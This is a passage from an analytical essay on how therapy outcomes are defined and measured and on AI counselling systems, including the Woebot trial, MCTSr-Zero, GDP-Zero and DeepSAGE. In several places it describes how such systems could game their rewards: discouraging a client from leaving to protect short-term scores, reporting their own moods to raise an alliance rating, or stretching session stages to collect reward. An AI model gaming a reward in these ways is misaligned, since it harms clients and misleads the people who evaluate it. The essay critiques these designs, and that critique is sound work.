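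The generative version was still far from an open conversation. Both versions followed the company's map, which led the user through the same few activities, mainly challenging a negative thought or listing things to be grateful for. In the generative version, the language model wrote some of the wording. Software checked everything the user typed, kept messages that suggested a risk of harm away from the model, and steered users back if they strayed off topic. The model's instructions forbade diagnosis and medical advice, and further software checked its replies before the user saw them.

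| Average result | Generative (81 people) | Scripted (79 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction, from 8 to 32 | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Bond with the app at the end, from 1 to 5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Problems the app summed up correctly, according to the user | 98% | 69% |
| Days of use | 10 | 9 |
| Sessions | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Conversational exchanges | 267 | 342 |

The large difference is in the third row, where a fixed set of categories would be expected to do badly. The scripted app misunderstood people's problems more often, yet its users were about as satisfied as the generative app's users and felt about as close to the app. They may not have realised that another version could understand them better. In the scripted group, 34% correctly identified which version they had, compared with 66% in the generative group, as would happen if two-thirds of each group had guessed "generative".

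Company staff read all 2,207 generated messages afterwards and found none that broke the rules they had set, but they disliked four. Three were replies in Spanish to a user who had typed a word of Spanish. The fourth told a user with a hangover that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". There were no serious adverse events, but the trial had excluded people with a suicidal plan or intent, or a suicide attempt in the past year.

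Campellone and colleagues did not design the trial to be large enough to detect differences between the versions, and they did not report whether anyone's depression or anxiety improved. The language model also predated most of the progress that has made open conversation with a chatbot practical.

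## When has therapy succeeded, and who decides?

Woebot's makers measured whether people liked the app and felt that it understood them. They could have measured depression, sleep or days off work instead, and any of these might have favoured a different version of the app. In a board game, the rules define winning and losing. A checkers player with no legal move has lost, regardless of who judges the game or what happens later.

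No rule fixes when a course of therapy ends. People stop because they feel better, move away, run out of money or lose patience with the therapist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Psychotherapy* (2026), almost 20% of clients leave treatment early. Events after treatment can also change anyone's opinion of what it achieved.

### Freud on ending an analysis

Freud had likened psychoanalysis to chess, and in 1937 he wrote about its endgame in *Analysis Terminable and Interminable*, which gives no firm rules for ending treatment. In practice, he wrote, an analysis is over when analyst and patient stop meeting. He thought they should stop once the patient no longer suffers from symptoms, anxieties and inhibitions, and the analyst judges that they have uncovered and worked through enough to make a relapse unlikely. The patient can report that the symptoms have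 gone, but the analyst has to predict whether they will return, and may be wrong.

Freud also considered a stricter standard, under which an analysis would end only when continuing it could not change the patient any further. He thought patients came closest to this when their troubles came mainly from a traumatic event.

Two of his examples show how a verdict can change years later. One man finished his analysis, married and stayed on good terms with his analyst, then reproached the analyst for missing his patient's hostility towards him. The analyst replied that there had been no sign of it at the time. (Historians identify the patient as Freud's colleague Sándor Ferenczi and the analyst as Freud.) The other patient was a woman whose leg pains had kept her from walking. After nine months of analysis she could walk again, and she stayed well through a series of family misfortunes. At almost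 any time in those years, everyone would have called her treatment a success. But more than a decade after the analysis, she had a serious operation, fell ill again and never recovered.

### Client, clinician and society

Strupp and Hadley (1977), in *A tripartite model of mental health and therapeutic outcomes*, traced much of the disagreement about therapy's results to the different interests of three parties. Sifneos (1987) summarises their criteria in *The Outcome of STAPP*, a chapter on a short form of psychoanalytic therapy. Society looks at behaviour and whether a person conforms, clients put their own wellbeing first, and clinicians compare the client with their theory of how a healthy personality works.

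If three parties can each answer only "well" or "unwell", there are 2³ = 8 possible combinations, and all three agree in two of them. Someone in a manic episode may feel better than ever while their family and psychiatrist are alarmed. In the master's thesis *Mental Health*, Silver (1977) quotes a writer who describes people with crippling emotional problems who still earn a living and look after their families, and others who have no symptoms but cannot fit into society.

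Such cases may be exceptions. Silver gave a questionnaire to about 1,000 patients of a family practice in Vancouver and looked for groups of answers that rose and fell together. The answers fitted three groups: physical symptoms, social functioning and personal distress. They also fitted two groups acceptably, with social functioning and distress largely merged. People who feel bad tend to function badly, so a client and an outside observer will often agree. However, all the answers came from the patients, so Silver could not check what anyone else thought of the patients.

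When researchers ask several parties, they find partial agreement. *Consensus derived client outcomes and clinician actions for youth online chat* reports the views of 43 young people, 33 clinicians and 14 researchers on what online chat counselling should achieve. At least 90% of each group rated feeling heard and validated as very important or essential. But 81% of the young people wanted "goals, answers and direction", compared with 55% of the clinicians. Scholich and colleagues found that chatbots made more than twice as many suggestions as human therapists. These young people might have liked that more than the clinicians would.

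Disagreement between client and therapist can itself be a sign that therapy is going badly. *Treatment "non-responders"* reports interviews with three psychoanalytic therapists and two patients of each, one who had done well and one who had not. Therapist and patient described the problem and the goals in similar terms in the successful pairs but not in the others, where the therapists tended to attribute the difficulties to the patient. With six patients, the study can't show whether the disagreement caused the poor results or resulted from them.

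Relatives and colleagues may also dislike a change that the client wants. *Negative effects in psychotherapy* gives the example of a client who becomes more assertive with them.

Letting the client decide could settle such disputes, but clients can be mistaken about themselves. *Reflection on the RANZCP position on the adverse effects of psychotherapy* calls patients' reports the most important measure of harm because the results of therapy are inherently subjective. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions people with addictions who wrongly believe that they can control their use. A conversation that challenges this belief may feel harmful to them and still be what they need.

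Clients are also easy to satisfy. Macmillan's *Evaluating Psychotherapies*, a textbook chapter, describes a survey of 2,900 readers of the American magazine Consumer Reports who had seen mental health professionals. Almost 90% were at least fairly well satisfied. When nearly all clients are satisfied, their ratings can do little to distinguish good treatment from mediocre.

With chatbots, the developer also judges whether therapy has succeeded. In *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health*, Arnaout, Goel and colleagues (2026) reviewed 135 papers from computational linguistics and found that half relied only on the field's standard technical measures, such as accuracy or overlap with a reference text. They point out that clinicians look for changes in symptoms, functioning and safety over time.

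### Scores and thresholds

Most trials use questionnaires without settling what counts as success. The PHQ-9 lists nine symptoms of depression, including low mood, loss of interest, poor sleep, tiredness and thoughts of being better off dead. The client rates how often each has been a problem over the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a total of 0 to 27. Totals of 5 to 9 count as mild, 10 to 14 as moderate, 15 to 19 as moderately severe and 20 or more as severe. The GAD-7 works the same way for seven symptoms of anxiety, with a total of 0 to 21.

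Researchers and health services turn these totals into verdicts by several rules, and supplement them with other measures.

| Standard | Common rule or measure | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Response | PHQ-9 falls by at least half | How unwell the client still is |
| Remission | PHQ-9 ends below 5 | How far the client has come, and whether it lasts |
| Reliable improvement | PHQ-9 falls by at least 6 points, or GAD-7 by at least 4 | Whether the client is now well |
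| Recovery, in England's NHS talking therapies | Client starts at or above 10 on the PHQ-9 or 8 on the GAD-7 and ends below both | Large improvements that stop short of the line |
| Functioning | Ratings of work, home life and relationships | Distress behind a good performance |
| Quality of life | Ratings of health, satisfaction or wellbeing | Whether therapy, money or physical health made the difference |
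| Personal goals | Client sets goals and rates progress, often from 0 to 10 | How one client's progress compares with another's |

Reliable improvement needs some explanation. Someone whose depression has not changed may still score 13 one week and 11 the next. In 1991 the American psychologists Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax published a way to check whether a change is larger than this noise:

reliable change index = (later score − earlier score) ÷ (SD × √2 × √(1 − r)).

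SD is the standard deviation, which measures how much scores differ between people, and r is the questionnaire's reliability, which measures how consistent its scores are, for example when the same people take it twice a few days apart. Noise alone would push the index beyond 1.96 in either direction only about one time in twenty. If SD is 5.4 and r is 0.84, the denominator is about 3.05, so a score has to change by about 6 points (3.05 × 1.96) for the index to reach 1.96.

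The rules can contradict each other. A fall from 9 to 4 counts as both a response and a remission, but a 5-point change is too small to be reliable. A fall from 27 to 14 is far larger than noise would explain, but it is not a response because 13 is slightly less than half of 27.

None of this shows that therapy caused the change. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy compares therapists with builders, who can take credit for progress on a site because bricks don't assemble themselves into a house. Clients often change without help, so a therapist can't take the same credit. Researchers therefore need a comparison group even if everyone agrees on the measure.

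### Different illnesses with the same total

The same total can also describe very different people. *Problematic assumptions have slowed down depression research* explains that a diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms, one of which must be low mood or loss of interest. Of the 256 possible combinations of five or more symptoms, 29 include neither of those two, so 227 meet the requirement. Two people with the diagnosis may have only one symptom in common.

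Fried and Nesse (2015), in *Depression is not a consistent syndrome*, counted the symptom combinations among 3,703 depressed outpatients at the start of a large American treatment study. Their finer list of symptoms allowed for 4,096 combinations, and they found 1,030. Of these, 501 occurred in only one patient each, and the most common occurred in only 1.8% of the patients. They concluded that depression may not be one consistent condition, and suggested that this could help explain why researchers have had trouble showing that treatments work.

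The National Elf Service's *The many faces of mental disorders* argues that this confuses a questionnaire with the illness it measures, and that counting combinations ignores how common each one is. It cites *Unveiling the Structure in Mental Disorder Presentations* (Spiller, Duek and colleagues, 2024), which used PHQ-9 answers from 46,259 people. Among those who met the criteria for depression, there were 222 combinations, but the ten most common covered 55.4% of the people.

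The two results are compatible. The PHQ-9 has one question for sleeping too little or too much and another for eating too little or too much, so people with opposite symptoms can give identical answers. Spiller and colleagues therefore could not have found close to 1,030 combinations. Even with opposite symptoms grouped together, nearly 45% of depressed people fell outside the ten most common patterns.

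Adding up the answers discards still more information. Fried and Nesse argue in *Depression sum-scores don't add up* that two people with equal totals may differ drastically in how ill they are. One client may score 10 on the PHQ-9 from bad sleep, tiredness, poor appetite and trouble concentrating. Another may score 10 with 3 of those points for thinking nearly every day about being better off dead. A counsellor should respond to these two clients very differently, so a PHQ-9 total could not serve as a state on a map of counselling.

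### Three clients

Suppose Maya starts therapy with a PHQ-9 score of 20 and finishes with 10, and Tom goes from 11 to 4. Ruth starts at 12. During therapy she leaves a partner who has been hurting her, and a month later she scores 18. Six months after leaving, she scores 6.

| | Maya | Tom | Ruth after a month | Ruth after six months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PHQ-9 | 20 to 10 | 11 to 4 | 12 to 18 | 12 to 6 |
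| Response | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Remission | No | Yes | No | No |
| Reliable change | Better | Better | Worse | Better |
| Below 10 at the end | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Tom passes every test, although Maya's score fell by more. Her clinician might want to continue, since her score is still 10, the usual threshold for suspecting depression. Maya may be delighted, because she can get out of bed and has gone back to work, which is all her employer sees.

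Tom's result may be less impressive than it looks. His starting score of 11 was barely above the threshold, and many people with that score would improve without treatment. He may also have sought help with something the PHQ-9 doesn't cover. If he wanted to stop avoiding his father and still hasn't phoned him, he could reasonably feel that therapy failed. His colleagues never noticed anything wrong, so they would have no opinion on whether it worked.

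Ruth's score a month after leaving shows a reliable deterioration. She is lonely, short of money and wonders whether she has made a mistake. Her therapist thinks she has finally done what she had wanted to do for years. Her parents, who believe that couples should stay together, blame the therapist, while a worker at a women's refuge would call it the best result of the three. Strupp and Hadley's "society" includes both the parents and the refuge worker, so even this one party may be divided. Six months after she left, Ruth and her therapist both favour the decision, her questionnaire score supports it, and only her parents still oppose it.

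Temporary setbacks also occur in established treatments. In exposure therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder, patients return to frightening memories in a controlled way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 10–20% of them get worse after they begin, then improve at the same rate as the other patients. In *Few negative effects of psychotherapy in a psychiatric day hospital*, three months after treatment, most patients reported that they had benefited, but 24% also reported periods of feeling bad because of the treatment.

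But some people get worse and stay worse. According to *No pain, no gain revisited*, 5% to 10% of adults in therapy trials are worse off at the end than at the start, though it's hard to tell how many would have deteriorated anyway. Ruth's score a month after she leaves can't show whether she is one of them. A therapist who explained every bad month as a step towards recovery would never notice a mistake. On the other hand, a chatbot rewarded according to scores after four weeks might learn to discourage clients like Ruth from leaving.

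### What patients call recovery, and how long it lasts

Patients value other things more than low symptom scores. In 2006 the American psychiatrist Mark Zimmerman and colleagues asked 535 outpatients with depression what mattered in deciding whether they were in remission. The patients most often chose signs of positive mental health, such as optimism and self-confidence, followed by feeling like their usual selves and functioning as usual. The PHQ-9 form has no question about optimism, and its question about how much symptoms interfere with work, home life and other people doesn't count towards the total.

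Philosophers also disagree about whether mental health is just the absence of illness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that view is attractive because it lets researchers measure symptoms without telling anyone how to live. If health also includes capacities such as confidence or self-understanding, somebody has to decide which capacities count. Some humanistic and existential therapists go further and aim mainly to help clients become freer or find meaning in their lives, rather than to treat a disorder. A client could make progress toward either of those aims while remaining sad.

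Remission often doesn't last either. A 2007 review by Vittengl and colleagues pooled studies of people who had recovered from depression with CBT and then stopped treatment. On average, 29% relapsed within one year and 54% within two. Briefer treatment may wear off sooner. In 2017, Ali and colleagues reported on 439 people who had reached remission after low-intensity CBT, mostly guided self-help, in the English health service. Within a year, 53% had relapsed. Many people counted as successes at the end of treatment would therefore not be counted two years later.

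A relapse puts the client in a new position, whereas a position in checkers can repeat exactly. *Suicidal ideation across depressive episodes*, which draws on nine years of follow-up, found that people's symptoms varied considerably from one episode to the next. Insomnia was slightly more consistent than the other symptoms, and even low mood and loss of interest were not very stable. The first treatment will also have changed the client, who may find the second easier because of what they learned, or may have lost faith in therapy.

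Whether relapse means failure depends on what therapy was supposed to do. An article in Psychiatric Times argues that therapy does not usually cure people, and that patients may come back with the same problem or a new one, as they do to a family doctor. On this view, fewer or shorter episodes would count as success even if the patient never recovered permanently.

### Treatments with a target and a last session

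Some treatments look much more like a game. In exposure treatment for a spider phobia, therapist and client can agree in advance on a series of steps: standing in the same room as a spider, approaching the jar, touching the glass and finally letting the spider walk over a hand. Anyone watching can tell which step the client has reached. The Swedish psychologist Lars-Göran Öst reported in 1989 on 20 people with specific phobias he had treated in single sessions averaging 2.1 hours. About four years after treatment, 90% were still much improved or completely recovered.

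Öst had no untreated group in that early report, but later controlled trials have also supported exposure for phobias. The treatment has a visible target, and the session has an end point. The client, the clinician and a bystander would usually describe the result in the same way, so success in therapy is not always a matter of opinion.

People can still disagree about whether treatment for a phobia has succeeded. A client treated for a fear of spiders may hold one while terrified, or manage it only because the therapist is there. Fear can also return after a successful treatment, especially in a different setting. Researchers have found little evidence that removing a phobia leaves its hidden cause to produce another symptom, as psychoanalysts used to argue.

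CBT for insomnia also has numerical targets. Clients keep a sleep diary, from which the therapist calculates

sleep efficiency = time asleep ÷ time in bed × 100%.

Someone who sleeps for six of the eight hours they spend in bed has a sleep efficiency of 75%. The therapist may ask them to spend only six hours in bed for a while, then lengthen the time as they sleep more soundly. Many programmes aim for about 85% and finish within six to eight sessions.

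Even for insomnia, how successful treatment looks depends on the measure. In 2015 Trauer and colleagues combined 20 trials of CBT for long-term insomnia. On average, treatment raised sleep efficiency by about 10 percentage points and helped people fall asleep 19 minutes sooner, but it added less than 8 minutes of total sleep. That would please a client who wanted to lie awake less but not one who wanted another hour of sleep.

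Fixed-length treatments for depression have a planned ending but a less concrete target. CBT commonly runs for 12 to 20 sessions. Interpersonal psychotherapy, which links depression to events such as a bereavement or a quarrel, also has a time limit. *Is IPT Time-Limited Psychodynamic Psychotherapy?* (Markowitz, Svartberg and Swartz, 1998) gives the therapy's two goals as ending the depression and solving the interpersonal problem, though a client might achieve one without the other.

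A basketball game also stops at a set time, and the rules make the score at that moment the result. A manual, a budget or a trial protocol sets the date of the last CBT session, but no rule makes the client's condition that day the final result. A client who is still depressed then may well need more treatment.

Outside trials, therapy often continues until the client is much better or gives up. Seligman (1995), in *The Effectiveness of Psychotherapy*, thought trials of fixed-length treatment missed this, so he used the Consumer Reports survey to study therapy as people received it. Respondents who had longer treatment reported more improvement, and those whose insurance limited its length or their choice of therapist did worse. But the survey had no control group, and people who were already doing well may have been more willing to continue.

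## Can tree search choose counselling replies without an end state?

In a board game, tree search ultimately gets its scores from finished games, but counselling has no equivalent end state. *MCTSr-Zero* (Lu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) adapts to counselling a search method that other researchers had used on olympiad mathematics, where there is a correct answer. It scores a reply by how well the reply meets 16 written standards, such as warmth and the handling of resistance. Lu and colleagues all work for one company, and they published the paper in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large conference on artificial intelligence.

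### From first draft to final reply

Suppose a client writes, "I haven't slept since the funeral." The program sends this to a language model with a prompt describing how a counsellor should reply. The model writes a first draft: "I'm so sorry. Have you tried going to bed at the same time every night?"

The model then marks its own draft. It criticises the draft against the 16 standards, gives it a score from 0 to 10 and suggests improvements. This borrows from Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a model revises its answers to fit a list of principles. Since a model may mark the same text differently each time, the program collects several scores and combines them:

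Q = ½ × (lowest score + mean score).

Scores of 7, 8 and 9 have a mean of 8 and a lowest value of 7, so the draft gets 7.5, halfway between the two. Scores of 5, 9 and 10 also have a mean of 8, but that draft would get only 6.5. The formula favours drafts with consistently decent scores over drafts with a mix of excellent and bad ones.

Next, the program decides what to work on. It can pick any existing draft, or go back to the client's message and start afresh. As in the game programs, the choice depends on a score plus a bonus for options that the search has rarely tried:

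Q + 2.8 × √((ln N + 1) ÷ n).

Here n is the number of visits to the option and N is the number of visits to its parent. If the parent has had four visits, a draft visited once gets a bonus of 4.3 points, and a draft visited three times gets 2.5. These bonuses are large enough on a ten-point scale to send the search back to a mediocre draft fairly often.

If the program picks an existing draft, the model rewrites it using the criticism. In the example, the criticism might be that advice about bedtimes comes too early. The rewrite, "I'm so sorry. Who did you lose?", scores 8.5. The program then updates the original draft, the parent, by the rule

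new Q of parent = ½ × (old Q of parent + Q of its best rewrite),

which raises it from 7.5 to 8.0.

If the program starts afresh, the model rewrites the prompt using the criticism of an earlier first draft. The new prompt might tell the counsellor to ask about the loss before offering advice. The model then writes a new first draft under this prompt, and the program keeps the prompt if the draft scores at least as well as the average of the earlier first drafts. If those scored 8.0 and 6.5, the average is 7.25, so a new draft scoring 7.6 would permanently replace the old prompt with the new one, even though the search has already found a reply that scored 8.5.

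The search stops when it has used up its budget, reached a set depth or quality, or stopped improving. It returns the draft with the highest Q.

### A tree of drafts

Below the first layer of MCTSr-Zero's tree, each branch is a revision of a reply rather than a move, as it would be in a game tree. After ten revisions, the client has still written only one message. The search revises the reply without simulating how the conversation would continue, so it never tests whether "Who did you lose?" leads the client to talk or to close the app.

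MCTSr-Zero therefore omits the step known in game programs as simulation. AlphaZero skips it too, but the results of finished games correct its network's estimates. Nothing comparable corrects the scores in MCTSr-Zero. If the model overrates replies that repeat the client's feelings in flowery language, more searching will find more of those replies.

Passing scores back also means something different here than in chess, where discovering a terrible move doesn't make a position worse because the player can decline to play it. Under the parent rule in MCTSr-Zero, a rewrite that scores 6.5 lowers the original draft's score from 7.5 to 7.0, even though the draft hasn't changed. Another draft with a score of 7.2 could then rank above it and become the final reply.

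The search is closer to editing than to planning, but it can still be useful. Human counsellors also improve when a supervisor criticises what they said, and a reply that has gone through several rounds of criticism may well be better than a model's first attempt.

### Results on PsyEval

Lu and colleagues used the search to turn case outlines, based on topics from online mental health resources, into full counselling dialogues. They then fine-tuned two open models on these dialogues to produce PsyLLM-Large and PsyLLM-Mini.

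To test the models, they built PsyEval, a benchmark of 64 cases, with four from each of 16 categories such as grief, addiction and academic pressure. Language models write the dialogues, including the clients' lines, and an AI judge, DeepSeek-V3, gives them a total score of up to about 100.

| Model | PsyEval score |
| --- | --- |
| PsyLLM-Large | 90.93 |
| PsyLLM-Mini | 90.72 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.89 |
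| GPT-4.1 | 85.65 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 83.80 |
| GLM-4-32B, from which they made PsyLLM-Large | 80.92 |
| GLM-4-9B, from which they made PsyLLM-Mini | 75.74 |

A separate experiment applied the search directly to GPT-4.1 mini. The model's score rose from 83.60 without search to more than 87 after one round and 90.18 after four. The same model scored 83.80 without search in the main comparison, so differences of a fifth of a point mean little. Much of the gain didn't need a tree, since the model scored over 86 when it criticised and rewrote its answer once.

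The general-purpose models in the comparison date from early 2025 or before, and companies have since released much stronger ones. The improvement from fine-tuning is more informative than the ranking. PsyLLM-Mini gained 15 points and almost matched a model more than three times its size. This may mean that good counselling replies are easy to teach, or that PsyEval scores mostly reflect a writing style that a small model can learn from examples.

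### Testing on the standards used for training

The second reading is hard to rule out, since the search and the benchmark use the same 16 standards. Lu and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and say it explains PsyLLM's lead, because training on the standards "ensures" that a model does well at what PsyEval measures. But then a high score shows that the training worked, not that the standards were worth training on.

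The experiment with GPT-4.1 mini has the same problem. The full search beat a version without the standards and the changing prompts, but this is expected because the scoring used the same standards.

In the method's favour, the experiment used separate models to mark the drafts and grade the results. DeepSeek-V3 also rated GPT-4.1 mini's improvements as better, so the search did more than exploit one model's quirks. The standards are also reasonable. They draw on a scale developed for rating the empathy of human therapists, on motivational interviewing and on Rogers's person-centred therapy. If someone had shown that clients recover faster when their counsellors meet these standards, a search that optimises for them would be a sensible way to help clients.

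The paper contains no such evidence, and no client took part. The standards describe how the counsellor comes across to an observer, often in phrases such as "the system seems to", and none measures whether the client starts sleeping again. The published scores imply that four of the standards count double, including warmth and expressiveness. A single standard with ordinary weight covers both ethics and the encouragement of constructive action. It is the only one on which another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored higher than both versions of PsyLLM.

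The sample dialogues also give some reason to doubt the marks. In one by PsyLLM-Large, a student writes that they feel tired and confused, and the counsellor's first reply uses a name the student hasn't given. Later the counsellor mentions the student's past attempt to talk things over with their mother, which the student never brought up. These details probably came from the case outline. One of the 16 standards is that the counsellor shouldn't make claims about experiences the client hasn't mentioned, and PsyLLM-Large averaged 4.46 on it, apparently out of 5.

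In another sample, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the client says that the session has really helped and thanks the counsellor, then sends four more messages of thanks. The counsellor answers each with a compliment. A human counsellor would have ended the session, but scoring replies for warmth gives a model little reason to end it.

Lu and colleagues list the judge's possible biases among the paper's limitations and say that they plan to add human evaluation.

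### Searching towards a donation

Yu and colleagues built GDP-Zero, a chatbot that asks people to donate to Save the Children. Before each message, it simulates several ways the conversation could continue, using a language model to write both sides.

Each branch of the tree is a type of move, such as appealing to emotion or proposing a donation. The program generates new wording as it moves through the branches and keeps up to three versions of each step. If it stored only one fixed version, an odd reply from the imaginary donor would distort everything the search explored after it.

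The program can score an imagined conversation at any point before it ends. It adds a question about whether the person would like to donate, and has the language model answer it ten times. Agreeing to donate counts as 1, a positive reaction as 0.5, a neutral one as 0, a negative one as −0.5 and a refusal as −1, and the score is the average. For example, four agreements, three positive reactions, two neutral ones and one refusal give (4 + 1.5 + 0 − 1) ÷ 10 = 0.45.

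Yu and colleagues first had ChatGPT judge which of two messages was more persuasive. When GDP-Zero ran 50 rounds of search per message, ChatGPT preferred its messages to those of plain ChatGPT 59% of the time, but each message took more than 12 minutes. Ten rounds took 36 seconds, and ChatGPT then preferred GDP-Zero's messages 51% of the time under the same settings and 58% with one setting changed.

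The researchers also had crowdworkers talk to the chatbots, 40 to GDP-Zero and 35 to plain ChatGPT. The GDP-Zero group rated their chatbot more convincing and less manipulative than the ChatGPT group rated theirs. On the question closest to the goal, how likely they were to donate, the GDP-Zero group answered 79% and the ChatGPT group 73%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

An earlier system was even more like a game. In *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021) describe a program that tries to persuade people of a position, such as that universities should keep charging fees. The program has a fixed graph of short arguments, with arrows showing which ones attack which, and uses tree search to choose arguments that suit a user's likely beliefs and concerns. In a study with human participants, it did better than a version that ignored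 those beliefs and concerns.

In both cases the designers chose the goal, and the person's answer shows whether the program has reached it. Yu and colleagues say they didn't test GDP-Zero on emotional support because participants would have had to pretend to need it, and the results might not have been genuine. A crowdworker who hears about a real charity, however, can actually decide whether to give.

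### Looking ahead in emotional support

Later researchers tried look-ahead search on emotional support anyway, using simulated clients, which are language models told to play a person seeking help. In *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter*, Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025) started from 100 conversations and used search to try eight strategies at each turn, such as asking a question or offering reassurance. After each reply, the program continued the conversation for a few turns, and a language model scored the supporter's messages for empathy, information, humanlike tone and choice of strategy. The search produced 423 conversations. The researchers then trained models to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

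*Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same four qualities and looked up to three turns ahead. Its system also runs a smaller search while talking to someone. In both projects, a reply earns credit when the supporter's later replies are good. Neither program scores the client's mood directly, so either could favour a conversation in which the supporter is empathetic but the client stays miserable.

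Both programs have something like an end state, the moment when the simulated client ends the conversation, but they treat it in nearly opposite ways. Zhao and colleagues kept a line of conversation as a good example only if it reached such an ending. Zou and colleagues score a line zero if the client ends it too early, which is the closest any of these methods comes to losing a game.

More recent simulations still lack a clear end state. In *CounselTraj* (2026), the simulated client ends the conversation when it "naturally feels complete". In *PSY-STEP* (2026), sessions last at most 20 turns, and the client gives the same exit signal whether the session has addressed their goals or they are likely to give up on it. Unlike the result of a chess game, that signal doesn't distinguish success from failure.

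Some evidence suggests that tree search improves the replies. When Zou and colleagues removed the search, their model's score for choosing the same strategies as human supporters fell from 63.6 to 53.5 out of 100. Zhao and colleagues compared bad examples found by their search with bad examples based on randomly chosen strategies. The search's examples gave two of three models clearly better strategy scores (34.5 against 31.8 for one of them) but made almost no difference for the third. As in the test of MentalGuide, these scores only measure agreement with human supporters.

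Evaluators judged Zhao and colleagues' model more effective than an ordinarily fine-tuned one in 58% of comparisons and less effective in 16%. Human experts preferred Zou and colleagues' system to GPT-4o, by then an old model, in 48.5% of comparisons and preferred GPT-4o in 16.3%. But both groups were judging the text of the replies and were not the people in distress.

*Preference Tree Optimization* (Baruch, Butman and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of looking ahead. The researchers trained an old, small model, Llama-2-7B, to do motivational interviewing with simulated patients who smoked or were obese. At each turn the model wrote several possible replies, and GPT-3.5 filled in two questionnaires about each, one on satisfaction with the session and one meant to measure the therapeutic alliance. GPT-3.5 judged the conversation immediately after the reply in one version of the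 training, and after five further messages in the other.

Baruch and colleagues tested the model in 96 simulated conversations after each of seven rounds of training. The version that looked ahead had the higher average every time, but the seven results aren't independent because each round built on the one before. The best scores were 3.98 with look-ahead and 3.78 without, compared with 3.45 before training. The difference between the two versions could be due to chance (p = 0.08). On the alliance questionnaire alone, look-ahead made a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03).

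GPT-3.5 supplied the scores for both the training and the test, so this study also measures success by what it trained for. Its alliance questionnaire is strange for a chatbot. It covers whether the therapist seemed to understand the client, but also whether it "shared its feelings with me" and let the client know when it was happy or sad, so a chatbot could raise its score by telling clients about its own moods.

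## Can a reward score stand in for getting better?

Tree search improves one reply at a time, whereas a reward used in reinforcement learning affects every later conversation. Counselling has no final result to reward, so developers have rewarded progress through a session plan, improvement in a simulated client's mood, and approval from users.

### Progress through a session plan

*DeepSAGE* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2026) divides the first session of CBT into eleven stages, from a greeting and a mood check to homework and feedback. Each stage has a written goal. After every message from the client, the program estimates from 0 to 1 how well the message meets the goal, and at 0.8 it moves to the next stage. It also moves on when the stage reaches its limit of two, three or ten turns. Otherwise, a trained network picks one of seven intentions for the next reply, such as offering support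 or identifying a harmful thought, and a language model writes the reply.

The network learns to pick intentions that earn a high reward. For each turn, the reward is

R = α × Rel + (1 − α) × SDC − λ × T.

- Rel is relevance. It adds the probability that the counsellor's reply follows from the client's message to the probability that the reply serves the stage's goal, so it lies between 0 and 2.
- SDC is the client's self-disclosure, from 0 to 1. It rises with the number of first-person pronouns and with mentions of personal matters such as family, work or the past.
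- T is the number of turns spent in the stage so far, and λ, set at 0.001, is the penalty for each of them.
- α, set at 0.5, divides the weight between relevance and self-disclosure.

If Rel is 1.2 and SDC is 0.6 on the third turn of a stage, the reward is 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.003, or 0.897.

The penalty is meant to discourage long stages, but it never exceeds 0.01 a turn, while simulated clients with anxiety earned the counsellor about 0.32 a turn through self-disclosure alone. In theory, a counsellor could collect more reward by extending each stage to its limit. The trained network didn't do this. It finished these sessions in about 46 replies, compared with 51 when the program picked intentions at random.

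A bigger problem is that the other terms don't measure whether the client is getting better. Relevance depends on what the counsellor writes, so it can be high even if the client makes no progress. "I always let my family down and I hate myself for it" would score well on self-disclosure because it contains four first-person pronouns and mentions family. Telling a counsellor this may help, but a client who recovers will have fewer such thoughts to disclose, so recovery could lower the score.

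The program can also complete its plan even if the client doesn't meet the goals. At the default settings, 39% of moves to a new stage happened because the turns ran out before the client met the goal.

Which counsellor did better depended on the measure of success. Among simulated clients with depression, a language model simply told to be supportive produced a larger average fall in distress than DeepSAGE (0.93 against 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1), but its clients disclosed less than half as much. The difference in distress could be due to chance. The distress measure also compares a client's starting level with the lowest level at any point in the session, so a client who cheered up briefly but finished in despair would count as improved.

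None of the seven intentions involves getting outside help. In tests with simulated emergencies, such as suicidal thoughts, the network consistently selected the intention of identifying harmful thoughts. Zhang, An and colleagues warn against using the system in its present form with real people.

Other developers reward agreement with a reference answer. *MIThinker* (2026) describes a motivational-interviewing chatbot that reasons before it replies. Part of the chatbot's reward depends on whether its reasoning picks the same strategy as the reference answer, and it earns a full point just for putting the reasoning in the right format.

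### Improvement in the client's mood

A reward can also depend on how the client reacts. Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clients Stop Following*, start from a chart that CBT therapists use, the cognitive conceptualisation diagram, which connects a client's history and beliefs with their thoughts, feelings and behaviour. A language model uses these charts to play clients who resist when the counsellor touches a sore point. The simulated client has an emotion score from 0 to 100 and ends the conversation if the score falls very low. Another model chooses the counsellor's strategy and earns these rewards:

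| What happens | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| The client's emotion score rises | Up to +1 |
| The client's emotion score falls | Down to −1 |
| The session moves forward in the plan | +0.5 |
| The session moves forward while the emotion score is above 70 | +2.5 |
| Each step away from the current stage | −0.1 |

The emotion score mostly reflects how interested and engaged the client feels in the conversation, which is different from how depressed they are. The counsellor earns the largest reward, 2.5 points, for advancing the plan while the client is in a good mood. A question that upsets the client can immediately reduce the reward by up to a point and prevent the counsellor from earning the 2.5 points for several turns, even if a good therapist would ask it.

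Qin and colleagues capped conversations at 35 turns, which they say was due to limited computing resources. They also acknowledge that the reward covers a single session and may not suit long-term goals. CBT practitioners who read the conversations gave the trained counsellor 4.23 out of 5 for its choice of strategies but only 3.51 for making progress after the client had resisted. Qin and colleagues suspect that training made the counsellor too rigid.

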